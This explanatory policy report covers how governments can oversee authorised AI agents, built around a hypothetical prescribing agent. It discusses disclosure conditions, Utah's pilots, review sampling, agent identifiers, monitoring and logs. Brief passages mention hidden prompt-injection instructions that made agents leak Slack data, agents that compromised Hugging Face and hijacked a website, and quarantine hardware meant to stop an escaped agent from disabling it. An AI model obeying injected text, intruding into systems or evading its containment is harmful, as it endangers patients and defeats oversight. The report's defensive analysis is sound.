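# How governments can see what the AI agents they authorise are doing, and work with other governments to oversee them

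## What it means to authorise an AI agent, and what a government cannot see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human supervision. For example, a system that picks a train to Lyon, pays for the ticket and rebooks if the operator cancels is an agent, whereas a chatbot that only lists the trains is not. Governments decide whether companies may offer agents to the public, and they also use agents in their own offices. Nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI of some kind. Officials from several countries, in the OECD working group that wrote *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), think agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

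Authorisation means any act by which a government lets an agent operate. It may be a licence, a purchase order, a place in a trial, or a set of market rules that the agent satisfies. The company that made the model, the company that runs the agent and the computers it runs on are often in three different countries, none of which is the country that authorised the agent.

In a hypothetical case, the health ministry of country A authorises an agent that renews prescriptions for people with high blood pressure and adjusts their doses. Nobody in A wrote any part of the agent, which a firm in country B built on a language model from a company in country C. The firm sells the agent and runs it for A's clinics on servers it rents in country D.

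### The model and the agent around it

The company in C supplies a large language model, a program that takes text in and puts text out. On its own the model cannot open a patient's chart or send anything to a pharmacy. It needs software that connects it to outside tools such as a browser. An early workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this software "scaffolding". In the invented case, the firm in B writes it. When a renewal falls due, the software sends the model the firm's standing instructions along with the patient's request. The model outputs a request for information, such as the latest kidney test, and the software fetches the result and sends it back. This repeats until the model produces a prescription, which the software sends off.

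The agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and permissions as well as its model. The firm's instructions might forbid raising a dose by more than one step in a month. If an employee in B deletes that line, the agent behaves differently although the model has not changed. Tools are the systems the agent can reach, such as the clinic's records or the pharmacy's ordering system. Permissions set what it may do with each tool, so an agent may be able to read a chart but not alter it. Even users typically cannot discover what permissions their agents hold, or revoke them, according to a brief by the computing society ACM described in Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

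Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes from earlier sessions that the software later feeds back to the model. As a result, two clinics that start with identical copies of an agent can find six months later that their agents treat similar patients differently. An agent may also hand parts of its job to sub-agents, each with its own instructions and sometimes with a model from another company. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for agents, says that a "single" agent is already often a group of instances running on several models. It argues that after an injury the law must first establish which AI caused it, which is unusually hard because AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge.

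CSET treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more independently it plans and adapts, and the more directly it acts. An official cannot tell from the model alone what kind of system they are being asked to authorise, because the same model can be used in a harmless chatbot and in an agent that prescribes medicine.

Even a thorough inspection before launch is not enough, because inspectors cannot check what an agent will read once it is in use. The ACM brief notes that language models cannot reliably tell legitimate content from malicious instructions hidden in it, and attackers have already used hidden instructions to make agents expose private Slack data. A sentence hidden in a referral letter could in principle do something similar to a prescribing agent.

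### Four ways to let an agent in

How much the ministry may ask depends on the legal route it takes.

Under an approval or licence, the agent may not operate until the ministry agrees. This is the ministry's strongest position, because it can refuse, and it can attach conditions that last as long as the licence does. But it can demand only what its statute allows, and the applicant cannot hand over information it does not have. If the company in C never gave its test results to the firm in B, the firm's application will not contain them. The ministry also approves the agent as it stood on a certain day, while both companies go on changing it.

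Under general market rules, the firm may usually sell the agent without seeking permission, provided it complies with the laws that apply to everyone, and the government tends to start asking questions after a complaint or an injury. The consultancy Access Partnership notes that the UK and the US both apply existing consumer law to agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads recent guidance from US federal agencies as a signal that they will expect companies to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. It also points to a California statute that stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Rules like these give a firm good reason to keep records, but the government doesn't automatically receive them. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe,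 and that experts doubt US law covers agents that go rogue. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose its files, but only after the damage has occurred, and mainly to the parties to the case.

In a supervised trial, which officials often call a "sandbox", the government admits the agent for a limited time and a limited number of people, and watches it closely. Because the firm wants a place in the trial, the ministry can ask for far more detail than it could under market rules, including the record of every prescription. But a trial covers too few prescriptions to rule out a low rate of harmful errors. If the agent writes *n* prescriptions without a harmful error, and errors are independent of each other, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, or 0.6% for 500 prescriptions. An agent with that error rate would make about 6,000 harmful errors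 in a million prescriptions, yet it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing the 500-prescription trial without any.

When the government buys the agent for its own hospitals, what it can see depends on a contract rather than a statute. The ministry may ask for anything the seller will agree to, including logs and advance notice of changes, even if no law in A mentions them. A large buyer will get more than a small one. But the contract binds the firm in B, which may be unable to make the developer in C provide anything. The government also has duties as a buyer. The UN human rights office, in a report summarised in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, counts procurement among the stages at which states must respect and protect human rights.

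A ministry can combine the routes, for instance by licensing the agent for private clinics and buying it for public ones.

### Who holds which piece of information

The literature on oversight often uses these names for the parties in the case. The company in C, which made the model, is the developer. The firm in B is the deployer because it runs the agent for its users. The clinics are the principals because the agent acts on their behalf. C's government is the home government and A's is the host government, where "host" does not refer to the servers in D.

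| Information | Who holds it | What the ministry has unless it asks for more |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the model: training, known weaknesses | Developer in C | Whatever C publishes |
| Design of the agent: instructions, tools, permissions, sub-agents | Deployer in B | The description in B's application or offer |
| Model version in use today | Developer in C; B too, if C announces changes | The version B named at the start |
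| Test results | C for the model, B for the whole agent | The results B chose to submit |
| Logs of what the agent read and did | Deployer in B, on servers in D; C may keep some of the model's inputs and outputs | Nothing |
| Prescriptions and patient outcomes | Clinics, pharmacies and hospitals in A | Access in principle, in separate systems with no link to the logs |

Suppose that five months after launch, A's hospitals admit an unusual number of patients who have fainted, and that the agent had recently raised the doses of many of them. The developer may have replaced the model. Someone in B may have edited the instructions. A sub-agent may be misreading kidney results because one laboratory switched units, or the clinics may have started sending the agent sicker patients. The ministry has the admission and prescription records, but these alone fit all four explanations. To distinguish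 between them, it needs the version history from C, and the old instructions and the logs from B.

The companies' view is not much better. The firm in B sees every dose but never learns who fainted. The developer in C sees, at most, the text passing through its model, and may not know that a health service depends on it. Responsibility is spread across the companies that develop, integrate and deploy an agent, a situation the think tank interface calls "many hands". It adds that some harms can be observed only over time or at scale. Public sources fill few of these gaps. According to the online survey chapter *Governance & Regulation*, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 deployed systems for the 2025 AI Agent Index and found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society.

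The ministry lacks visibility, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) defines as information about who uses an agent, where, why and how. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the paper in its pages on agents. The paper's proposals, which include agent identifiers and activity logs, concern agents that are already running. For a government that has to decide whether to let an agent run at all, visibility must also include how the companies designed it.

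Design information (the top four rows of the table) changes only when somebody changes or retests the agent, so a ministry can receive it in batches, with the application and again at each update. Commercial secrecy is the usual obstacle to obtaining it. Deployment information, meaning the logs and the outcomes, accumulates constantly and contains many of patients' medical details. CSET warned that many mechanisms for making agents visible may be in tension with designs that put privacy and security first, and a prescribing agent is an especially clear example.

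A ministry that has one kind of information cannot deduce the other from it. If it has only the instructions that limit dose increases, it cannot tell whether the agent followed them. If it has only a log that shows a doubled dose, it cannot tell whether the limit was missing or the model ignored it. The ministry may also want information that nobody has, because even the developer may be unable to explain why its model chose that dose for that patient.

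### Whether states owe each other care over agents

If the agent harms patients in A, the ministry can pursue the firm in B. Under due diligence, an old doctrine of international law, A may also be able to turn to the governments of B, C and D, and may itself owe something to a neighbouring country if the agent does damage there.

The doctrine goes back at least to the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In the Trail Smelter case of 1941, about air pollution that drifted from Canada into the United States, a tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause significant injury in another state. The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from the Corfu Channel case, which arose after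 mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships in 1946 and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania should have given warning, since a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. UNIDIR draws two conditions from the judgment, that the state must know of the potential harm and that reasonable action on its part must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The duty is one of conduct, so a state that makes its best efforts has complied even if the harm occurs.

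The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, applied this law to agents in *AI Agents & Global Governance* (2025) and in a shorter Just Security article, *Governing AI Agents Globally*. On its reading, states that allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory must try to prevent or mitigate harm to other states, and to companies and people there, whether the agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. The article says that states "arguably" have this duty, but it states without qualification that a state's own use of agents must not undermine another state's sovereignty.

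In the invented case, C's government would have to act if it learned that a model from its territory was producing dangerous doses abroad and had the power to make the developer fix it. The servers are in D, so D's government easily meets the territorial test. It probably fails the knowledge test, because it has no particular reason to know what runs on them.

Governments disagree, however, about whether the duty binds them in matters of computing. A UN group of governmental experts wrote it down in 2015 as a voluntary norm. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) notes that Israel, Canada and the UK still describe it as voluntary. Sceptics also point out that the court in Corfu Channel was applying the law on the passage of ships, and that it has since warned against carrying a duty to prevent harm over from one treaty to others. The International Law Commission, the UN body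 that works on codifying international law, took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025. Its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, asked in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast whether the court has opened the door to a general duty not to harm other states or has kept due diligence tied to specific rules. Mario Oyarzábal, a fellow member of the commission, agreed with her that it should not yet take a categorical position on the legal character of due diligence (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, 2026). A ministry in A would be unwise to build a court case on the duty, but can already use it as a statement of how governments have said they ought to behave.

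Under the knowledge condition, the less a government looks, the less it has to answer for. The UN experts' 2021 report applies the norm only if a state is "aware or has been notified in good faith", and it imposes no duty to monitor everything that happens on the state's networks. Okwori would close this gap by interpreting due diligence to include a duty to monitor, but admits that this raises privacy problems. Oyarzábal wants the commission to examine an "ought to have known" standard, under which better technology raises what a state is expected to know; he would also take each state's capacities into account. According to a post on a Columbia Law School blog, the international courts have moved in that direction for the environment, holding that a judge should determine the required care objectively rather than leave it largely to the state's discretion. Nobody has established that the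 same holds for software.

In the meantime, A's ministry can send the governments of B and C a documented notice, which would make it hard for either to claim later that it didn't know. The ministry needs evidence to write that notice, however, and the 2021 text concerns internationally wrongful acts, a category that may well not include a private firm's faulty dosing software.

Another objection is that the harm may be unforeseeable. The Just Security article concedes that states usually answer for foreseeable harms, and that what an agent does may be unpredictable. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) replies that the law is moving away from what officials intended and towards effects, causation and what a reasonable state would have foreseen. That removes the need to reconstruct the intentions behind an opaque system,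 but the objection still holds for harm that no reasonable official would have expected. How much harm falls into that category depends on how specifically it is described. An official who could not have predicted a particular wrong dose for a particular patient could still predict that a prescribing agent will sometimes get a dose wrong. Similarly, a government can hardly call intrusion by an agent unimaginable after the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI agents compromised the company Hugging Face and hijacked a German website, both of which Tsvetelina van Benthem recounts in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026).

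Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that states must regulate AI even without scientific certainty about the danger. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof is no reason to wait when harm may be serious and irreversible. But their argument concerns human extinction and depends heavily on the size of that loss, so it gives only weak support to a duty about blood-pressure tablets. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines schemes that pay victims without proof of fault, such as those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. Such a scheme would help A's patients whether or not anyone could have foreseen the error, but states would first have to agree on one, and according to the paper their rivalry over AI makes agreement harder.

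The remaining question is attribution, the legal step of treating an act as the state's own. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains, from the UN's articles on state responsibility, that when an organ of the state deploys a system, the organ's conduct counts as the state's, whatever executed the individual action. The Just Security article's claim that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state is therefore too broad. The claim is stronger where a private company runs the agent, because the state must then have had "effective control". The International Court of Justice set a very high bar for this in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986, finding that financing, organising and equipping an armed group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough. Merely licensing a prescribing agent falls far short of that standard.

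Due diligence avoids this problem because the wrong is the state's own failure to act. In the Tehran Hostages case, the court held a state responsible for failing to protect diplomats from attackers who were not acting on its behalf. So if A only licenses the agent and it causes harm across the border, A is responsible at most for carelessness, and only if the contested duty exists. If A's ministry buys the agent and runs it in public hospitals, the agent's acts are A's acts, and A could not defend itself by saying that a machine in D had done them. A neighbour would still have to show that those acts broke a rule of international law, and van Benthem treats it as an open question whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent.

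## Setting disclosure conditions before an agent is authorised

The ministry in A has its best chance of learning about the agent before authorising it, while the firm in B still wants its approval. At that stage, the ministry can set disclosure conditions, meaning information that a company must supply to get an authorisation and must keep current to retain it. Once clinics have reorganised their work around the agent, the ministry's threat to withdraw it is much less believable.

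### What to ask for, and from whom

| Condition | What a usable answer contains | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and limits | Patients, illnesses and medicines covered; cases in which the agent must stop | Deployer in B |
| Tools and permissions | Every system the agent can reach, and whether it can read, change or send | Deployer in B; clinics in A can check the answer |
| Underlying model | Developer's name, exact version, and whether that version can change without warning | Deployer in B, with confirmation from the developer in C |
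| Test results | Version tested, number and kind of cases, failures | Developer in C for the model, deployer in B for the whole agent |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person, who that is, and what they see | Deployer in B, with the clinics that provide the staff |
| Sub-contractors | Hosting companies, suppliers of sub-agents, anyone able to read the data or alter the agent | Deployer in B |
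| Notice of change | Which changes, and how far in advance | Developer in C tells B, and B tells the ministry |

An official should be able to check each answer later. If the firm writes that the agent renews seven named medicines for adults who already take them, raises a dose by at most one step a month, and stops when the latest kidney test is over six months old, an official can compare that statement with the prescription records. A statement such as "The agent supports the management of high blood pressure" is too vague to check in this way.

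Permissions are the easiest item to verify because A's own clinics grant them. If the application describes read-only access to charts and B then asks a clinic for an account that can edit them, the clinic can spot the discrepancy without help from abroad. The model version is harder to verify because developers often keep a product's name while replacing the model behind it, so B should state whether its software calls one fixed version or whichever version is current. For the same reason, test results should name the model version tested. A good score for the model alone is weak evidence about the whole agent.

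Where people must approve the agent's decisions, the ministry should ask how many each person handles in an hour. A nurse who confirms 200 renewals an hour is not reviewing them. The authorisation should also require the firm to keep activity logs, allow audits and report incidents, since a firm has little reason to accept these conditions afterwards.

### What existing instruments require

None of the main instruments would put all of these answers on the ministry's desk today.

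Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI comes closest in content to a set of disclosure conditions. According to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data, set checkpoints that require human approval, test the agent, restrict it to an approved list of services, and inform and train its users. It covers agents that an organisation buys as well as those it builds. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company could follow every recommendation without disclosing anything to a government. A ministry elsewhere can make the recommendations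 binding by requiring applicants to document how they meet each one.

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office, sets binding rules for how federal agencies use AI. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. For "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect the public, they must also test the system before deployment, assess its impact before and during use, ensure human oversight, and offer affected people a remedy or appeal, according to the National Law Review. An agency that waives one of these practices must publish the waiver and its justification. The memorandum is a good model for a ministry that buys an agent for public hospitals, but it does not cover an agent that a private clinic subscribes to, and a yearly inventory can easily miss changes to a model that is updated every few months.

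The EU AI Act has the most detailed list. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, a company must write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and must keep it up to date. The documentation describes the system's purpose and version, the other software and hardware it interacts with, how the company developed it and with what data, the arrangements for human oversight, the tests and their results, and later changes. National authorities can obtain the documentation with a reasoned request. Under the Act, the firm in B is the "provider" because it sells the agent under its own name, and the clinics that use the agent are "deployers".

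These duties do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. A prescribing agent would probably belong to the second group. The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Until then, a European ministry that wants the Annex IV file for a prescribing agent will have to ask for it in a licence or contract, though firms that intend to sell in Europe in 2028 will need to write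 the file anyway.

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a public questionnaire through which organisations report how they apply a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. Version 2.0 includes questions about agents. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, published early findings in December 2026. Of 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, its memory and the systems it connects to. Some of the other 18 may do so without having reported it, but participation is voluntary, so the organisations that report are probably more careful than average. A ministry should therefore expect some applicants never to have made the assessment it asks for. Being small is a poor excuse, since one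 of the reporting organisations, a micro-enterprise, checks each AI tool for what it can reach and what it could do without a human.

Firms will probably find the question about human approval less burdensome. The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, by Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Yuko Harayama, draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None of the organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and many already had checkpoints where a person must approve the next step.

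### Staged authorisation in Utah

Utah has written conditions of this kind into contracts. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the relevant profession can together waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months and extend the waiver at most twice. Under one agreement, which runs until 5 October 2027, Nolla Health lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne.

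The company first describes its system and proposes safety benchmarks. Outside clinicians and a working group of the state medical board then comment, and most applicants revise their proposals several times, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The final proposal becomes part of the contract. In the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state permits Nolla to use AI "solely as outlined in the Proposal", and every party must sign any amendment. Nolla also had to submit its user terms before launch, and they may not exclude its liability for medical harm. The state publishes the agreements, so a ministry in another country can reuse the clauses.

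The medical board has not always had this role. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned only after the fact about an earlier agreement, with the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. A ministry that consults its physicians late risks similar objections.

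Nolla's system may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels for mild acne in adults. The state's "hard stops" require it to block or escalate certain cases, including those of pregnant patients and people with severe acne. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system chooses from approved treatment pathways and cannot depart from them (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

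Within those limits, the company's freedom grows in three stages, which two sources describe differently. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, a physician checks a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says instead that two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, later reviews are weekly, and the final sample is monthly and covers at least 10% of prescriptions. It also says that moving to the second stage requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases", which a first stage of 100 patients could hardly supply. Such a mismatch is a reason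 for a ministry to refer everyone to the signed text rather than paraphrase it.

The state may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and a critical failure or severe adverse event returns every prescription to human review. A one-off licence decision does not provide for this return to review, so the ministry can only tolerate a problem or shut the service down.

The invented agent in A would be a harder case than acne because it changes doses, which only a physician may do in Utah's renewal pilots. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the state lets Doctronic's AI renew 192 drugs, some of them for hypertension. The ministry could follow Utah by authorising renewals first and treating dose changes as a separate task with its own stages. It would also need enough physicians to handle the requests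 the agent passes on. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of early cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. At that rate, 10,000 requests a month would leave A's physicians with 2,800 to handle.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration needed to review it first. A's ministry should similarly ask the applicant which other permits the agent needs and request copies of them.

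### What a sample of decisions can detect

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's prescriptions is wrong, errors are independent, and reviewers recognise every error they see. The chance that one prescription is correct is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* reviewed prescriptions are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Decisions checked | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong |
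|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

If each of Utah's first 100 patients receives one prescription, the first stage will more likely than not reveal a problem with an agent that errs once in 100 prescriptions, but will usually miss one that errs once in 1,000. The stage still protects those patients, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before it goes out. But its results are weak evidence about what will happen when the physician no longer checks prescriptions before they go out.

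If an agent writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and reviewers later check a 10% sample, they will check 200 decisions a month and take 15 months to reach 3,000, which is longer than Utah's initial 12-month term. Finding one error in 100 decisions would also leave the true error rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%.

Real reviewers also miss errors, and if they catch only half, the ministry needs about 6,000 decisions instead of 3,000. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. A long run of correct prescriptions produces this bias. Reviewers also cannot catch an error that is already in the patient's record. If a laboratory has switched units, the physician reads the same misleading kidney result as the agent. That kind of mistake would show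 up only in patients' later health.

The assumption that errors are independent usually fails as well, and a ministry can use this by sampling the cases where errors are likely to cluster. Suppose 2% of patients have damaged kidneys, and the agent gets 5% of their doses wrong but makes no other errors. The overall error rate is then 0.1%, so a random sample of all patients needs about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of including an error. A sample of only the kidney patients needs 59. Utah has moved in this direction with its Doctronic pilot. At first the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, and the office must still approve the move.

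The ministry also has to decide what counts as an error. Agreement between physician and AI is a convenient measure, but physicians also disagree with each other. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians reviewing Doctronic's recommendations agreed with them as often as they agreed among themselves, and the disagreements generally involved mild risk. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but one dangerous dose in 1,000 would be hard to tell apart from ordinary disagreement, and an agent could pass a 95% agreement test while making dangerous errors far more often than that. Utah's separate requirement of no missed hard stops addresses part of this problem, but its value depends on how many hard-stop cases occur. If there are only ten and the system catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To get enough cases before launch, a ministry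 can test the agent on several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a stop.

### Objections from companies, and the limits of a ministry's power

Companies have a weak case for treating most of the answers as trade secrets, though they will make it. Physicians need to know the dose limits to work with the agent safely, clinics already know which of their systems it can enter, and a version number reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. Utah publishes the full list of medicines in its prescribing agreements, and several companies have still signed them. Companies have a better case for protecting the agent's standing instructions and failed tests, which a competitor could copy and an attacker could exploit. The ministry can take those in confidence, or read them on B's screen without keeping a copy. Either way, it has to be able to keep them secret, and B may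 reasonably ask who in A will see them and whether A's own software firms have connections in the ministry.

Updates are a more serious difficulty because they undermine the evidence as well as the paperwork. If the developer in C replaces the model every four months and reviewers check 200 decisions a month, they will check at most 800 decisions per version. If 0.1% of prescriptions are wrong, that gives them a 55% chance of catching at least one error. The ministry could insist on a fixed version, but then patients would miss out on improvements, security fixes would be delayed, and the developer may stop offering the old version.

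The ministry could sort changes by their likely effect. B could correct the wording of a reminder without asking. It would need the ministry's consent for a new model, a new tool, a wider permission or a looser dose limit, and would first have to run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and explain where the prescriptions differ. The new version would then go back to an earlier stage of review. B could make urgent security fixes without prior consent, but would have to notify the ministry within a day. In a related arrangement, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI medical devices have a plan of future changes approved in advance. B can't test or seek consent for a model change that C hasn't told it about, so the ministry should ask to see the clause in which C promises to give notice.

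Some deployers will truthfully answer that the developer never told them how the model works. The ministry can let C send its answers directly and in confidence, so that B never sees them. The EU AI Act addresses the same problem by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. If C still refuses, the ministry can partly compensate by asking B for more tests of the finished agent, which don't require knowledge of the model's design. These tests will not reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for, so the ministry has reason to authorise less when an answer remains "unknown". For example, it could let the agent renew prescriptions but not change doses.

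A small country may get no answer. If A has two million people and C has customers everywhere, C loses little by ignoring a questionnaire, and a ministry that insists may end up with no agent while its clinicians quietly paste patients' notes into an ordinary chatbot. A has more leverage with B, a smaller firm for which a national health service is a valuable customer. The ministry can also ask B and C for copies of whatever they have already filed with larger regulators, which takes them almost no work, and neighbouring countries can agree on one questionnaire so that refusing it means losing several markets. A can enforce some conditions without anyone else's cooperation. Its clinics decide what the agent's account can open, and its pharmacies can reject any dose above a limit that the ministry sets, whatever model is running in D.

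## Identifying agents and recording what they do

The ministry learns from the disclosure conditions how the companies designed the agent. Once clinics in A start using it, the ministry also needs to know which agent took a given action and what it had read beforehand. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out three measures for this. An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent and can link it to a responsible party. Real-time monitoring checks the agent's actions as they happen, so that someone can intervene. An activity log records its inputs, actions and tool use. The paper offers these as options and calls for more research before anyone makes them compulsory.

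| Measure | Least intrusive version | Most intrusive version | What the ministry could learn about a doubled dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A mark showing that some agent was involved | A unique identifier linked to the agent's version, tools, deployer and user | Whether an agent ordered it, and which one |
| Real-time monitoring | An automatic check against a few fixed rules, with nothing stored | Constant analysis of everything the agent does, combined with data on other agents | Whether it broke a rule that somebody had thought to write |
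| Activity log | Summaries, or a sample of actions | Every input, output and tool call | What the agent had read before it ordered the dose |

### How the three measures work

The designer of an identifier has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and how precisely it singles out one agent. A watermark can mark an image, though a determined user can often remove it. When an agent sends a request to another computer system, such as an order to a pharmacy, a line of text at the top of the request can carry the identifier. Anyone can type such a line, so a unique identifier also needs a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check.

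Chan and colleagues propose attaching an "agent card" with further information to the identifier. The card could describe the underlying system (test results, earlier incidents), the copy in use (tools, permissions, goal), and the people and companies behind it. A pharmacy could then refuse orders from agents without certain test results. A regulator who received a complaint could look up the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. The identifier alone reveals almost nothing about the patient, but adding a card that lists the agent's user and goal could reveal a diagnosis to every system the agent contacts.

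Real-time monitoring software checks each action an agent tries to take and can block it, pause it until a person approves, or alert somebody. It doesn't need to keep a record of the action. Since the software has to decide immediately, it is best at enforcing clear rules, such as a ban on raising a patient's dose by more than one step in a month. It can also combine information about several agents. If two clinics treat the same patient and each clinic's agent raises the dose by one step, neither agent has broken the rule, but a monitor with access to both orders can flag the combined increase. It would miss harm that builds up slowly, for instance if every dose were within the limits but slightly too high for elderly patients.

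Monitoring doesn't require anyone to keep records. Some companies that run language models offer business customers monitoring with little or no logging, and Chan and colleagues cite a Google service that kept logs for only 72 hours. A ministry that accepts an assurance that an agent is monitored in real time may later find that investigators have no records to read.

A basic log might record only that the agent raised a dose at 10:42. A full log would also contain the kidney result the agent fetched, the instructions in force and the text the model produced before ordering the change. When patients start fainting, an investigator needs the full log to tell whether the agent misread a laboratory result or an instruction had been deleted. But full logs cost more to store, take skilled people to interpret and contain more patient data, so Chan and colleagues suggest matching the detail to the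 risk. US futures regulators similarly collect identifying information from traders above a certain size. The ministry could require a short entry when the agent renews a prescription unchanged and a full record whenever it changes a dose.

### Standards and products since 2024

A quick and common way to connect an agent is to give it a person's password. If a clinic gives an agent a doctor's password, the pharmacy's records will show the doctor placing every order, so nobody can tell which ones the agent placed. NIST, the US standards agency, warns against this in its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. It wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

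Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists. The OAuth 2.0 standard lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password, and the SPIFFE standard gives identities to programs that run on an organisation's servers. Many early agents use a permanent key instead. Anybody who copies the key can use it, so it does not prove who made a request. NIST recommends credentials that are limited in scope, change, and work only with the intended recipient. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

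NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is planning a project on agents. The work began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asks what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should be permanent or last for a single task. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has published a summary of the comments but has not yet drafted a project description, and the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". A blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

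So far the project concentrates on agents that organisations run themselves. As the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in its summary, *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project does not yet cover external agents from untrusted sources. It should therefore help B issue sound credentials to its own agent, but be less useful to a pharmacy that receives an order from an agent nobody in A has heard of.

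Companies have also built monitoring products, such as Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). The platform confines each agent to an isolated part of the computer and can quarantine one that tries to leave. The quarantine is controlled from separate hardware, which should make it harder for an escaped agent to switch it off.

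These tools deal with technical permission, which can differ from legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was legally valid. For example, B's agent might still hold a working credential for the pharmacy system a day after the ministry suspended its authority to change doses. Practice also lags behind the available tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confine it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. Its review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

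### A proposal for registering agents

Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met in August 2026 for a workshop on the infrastructure that agents need. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published the resulting design for an identification system later that month.

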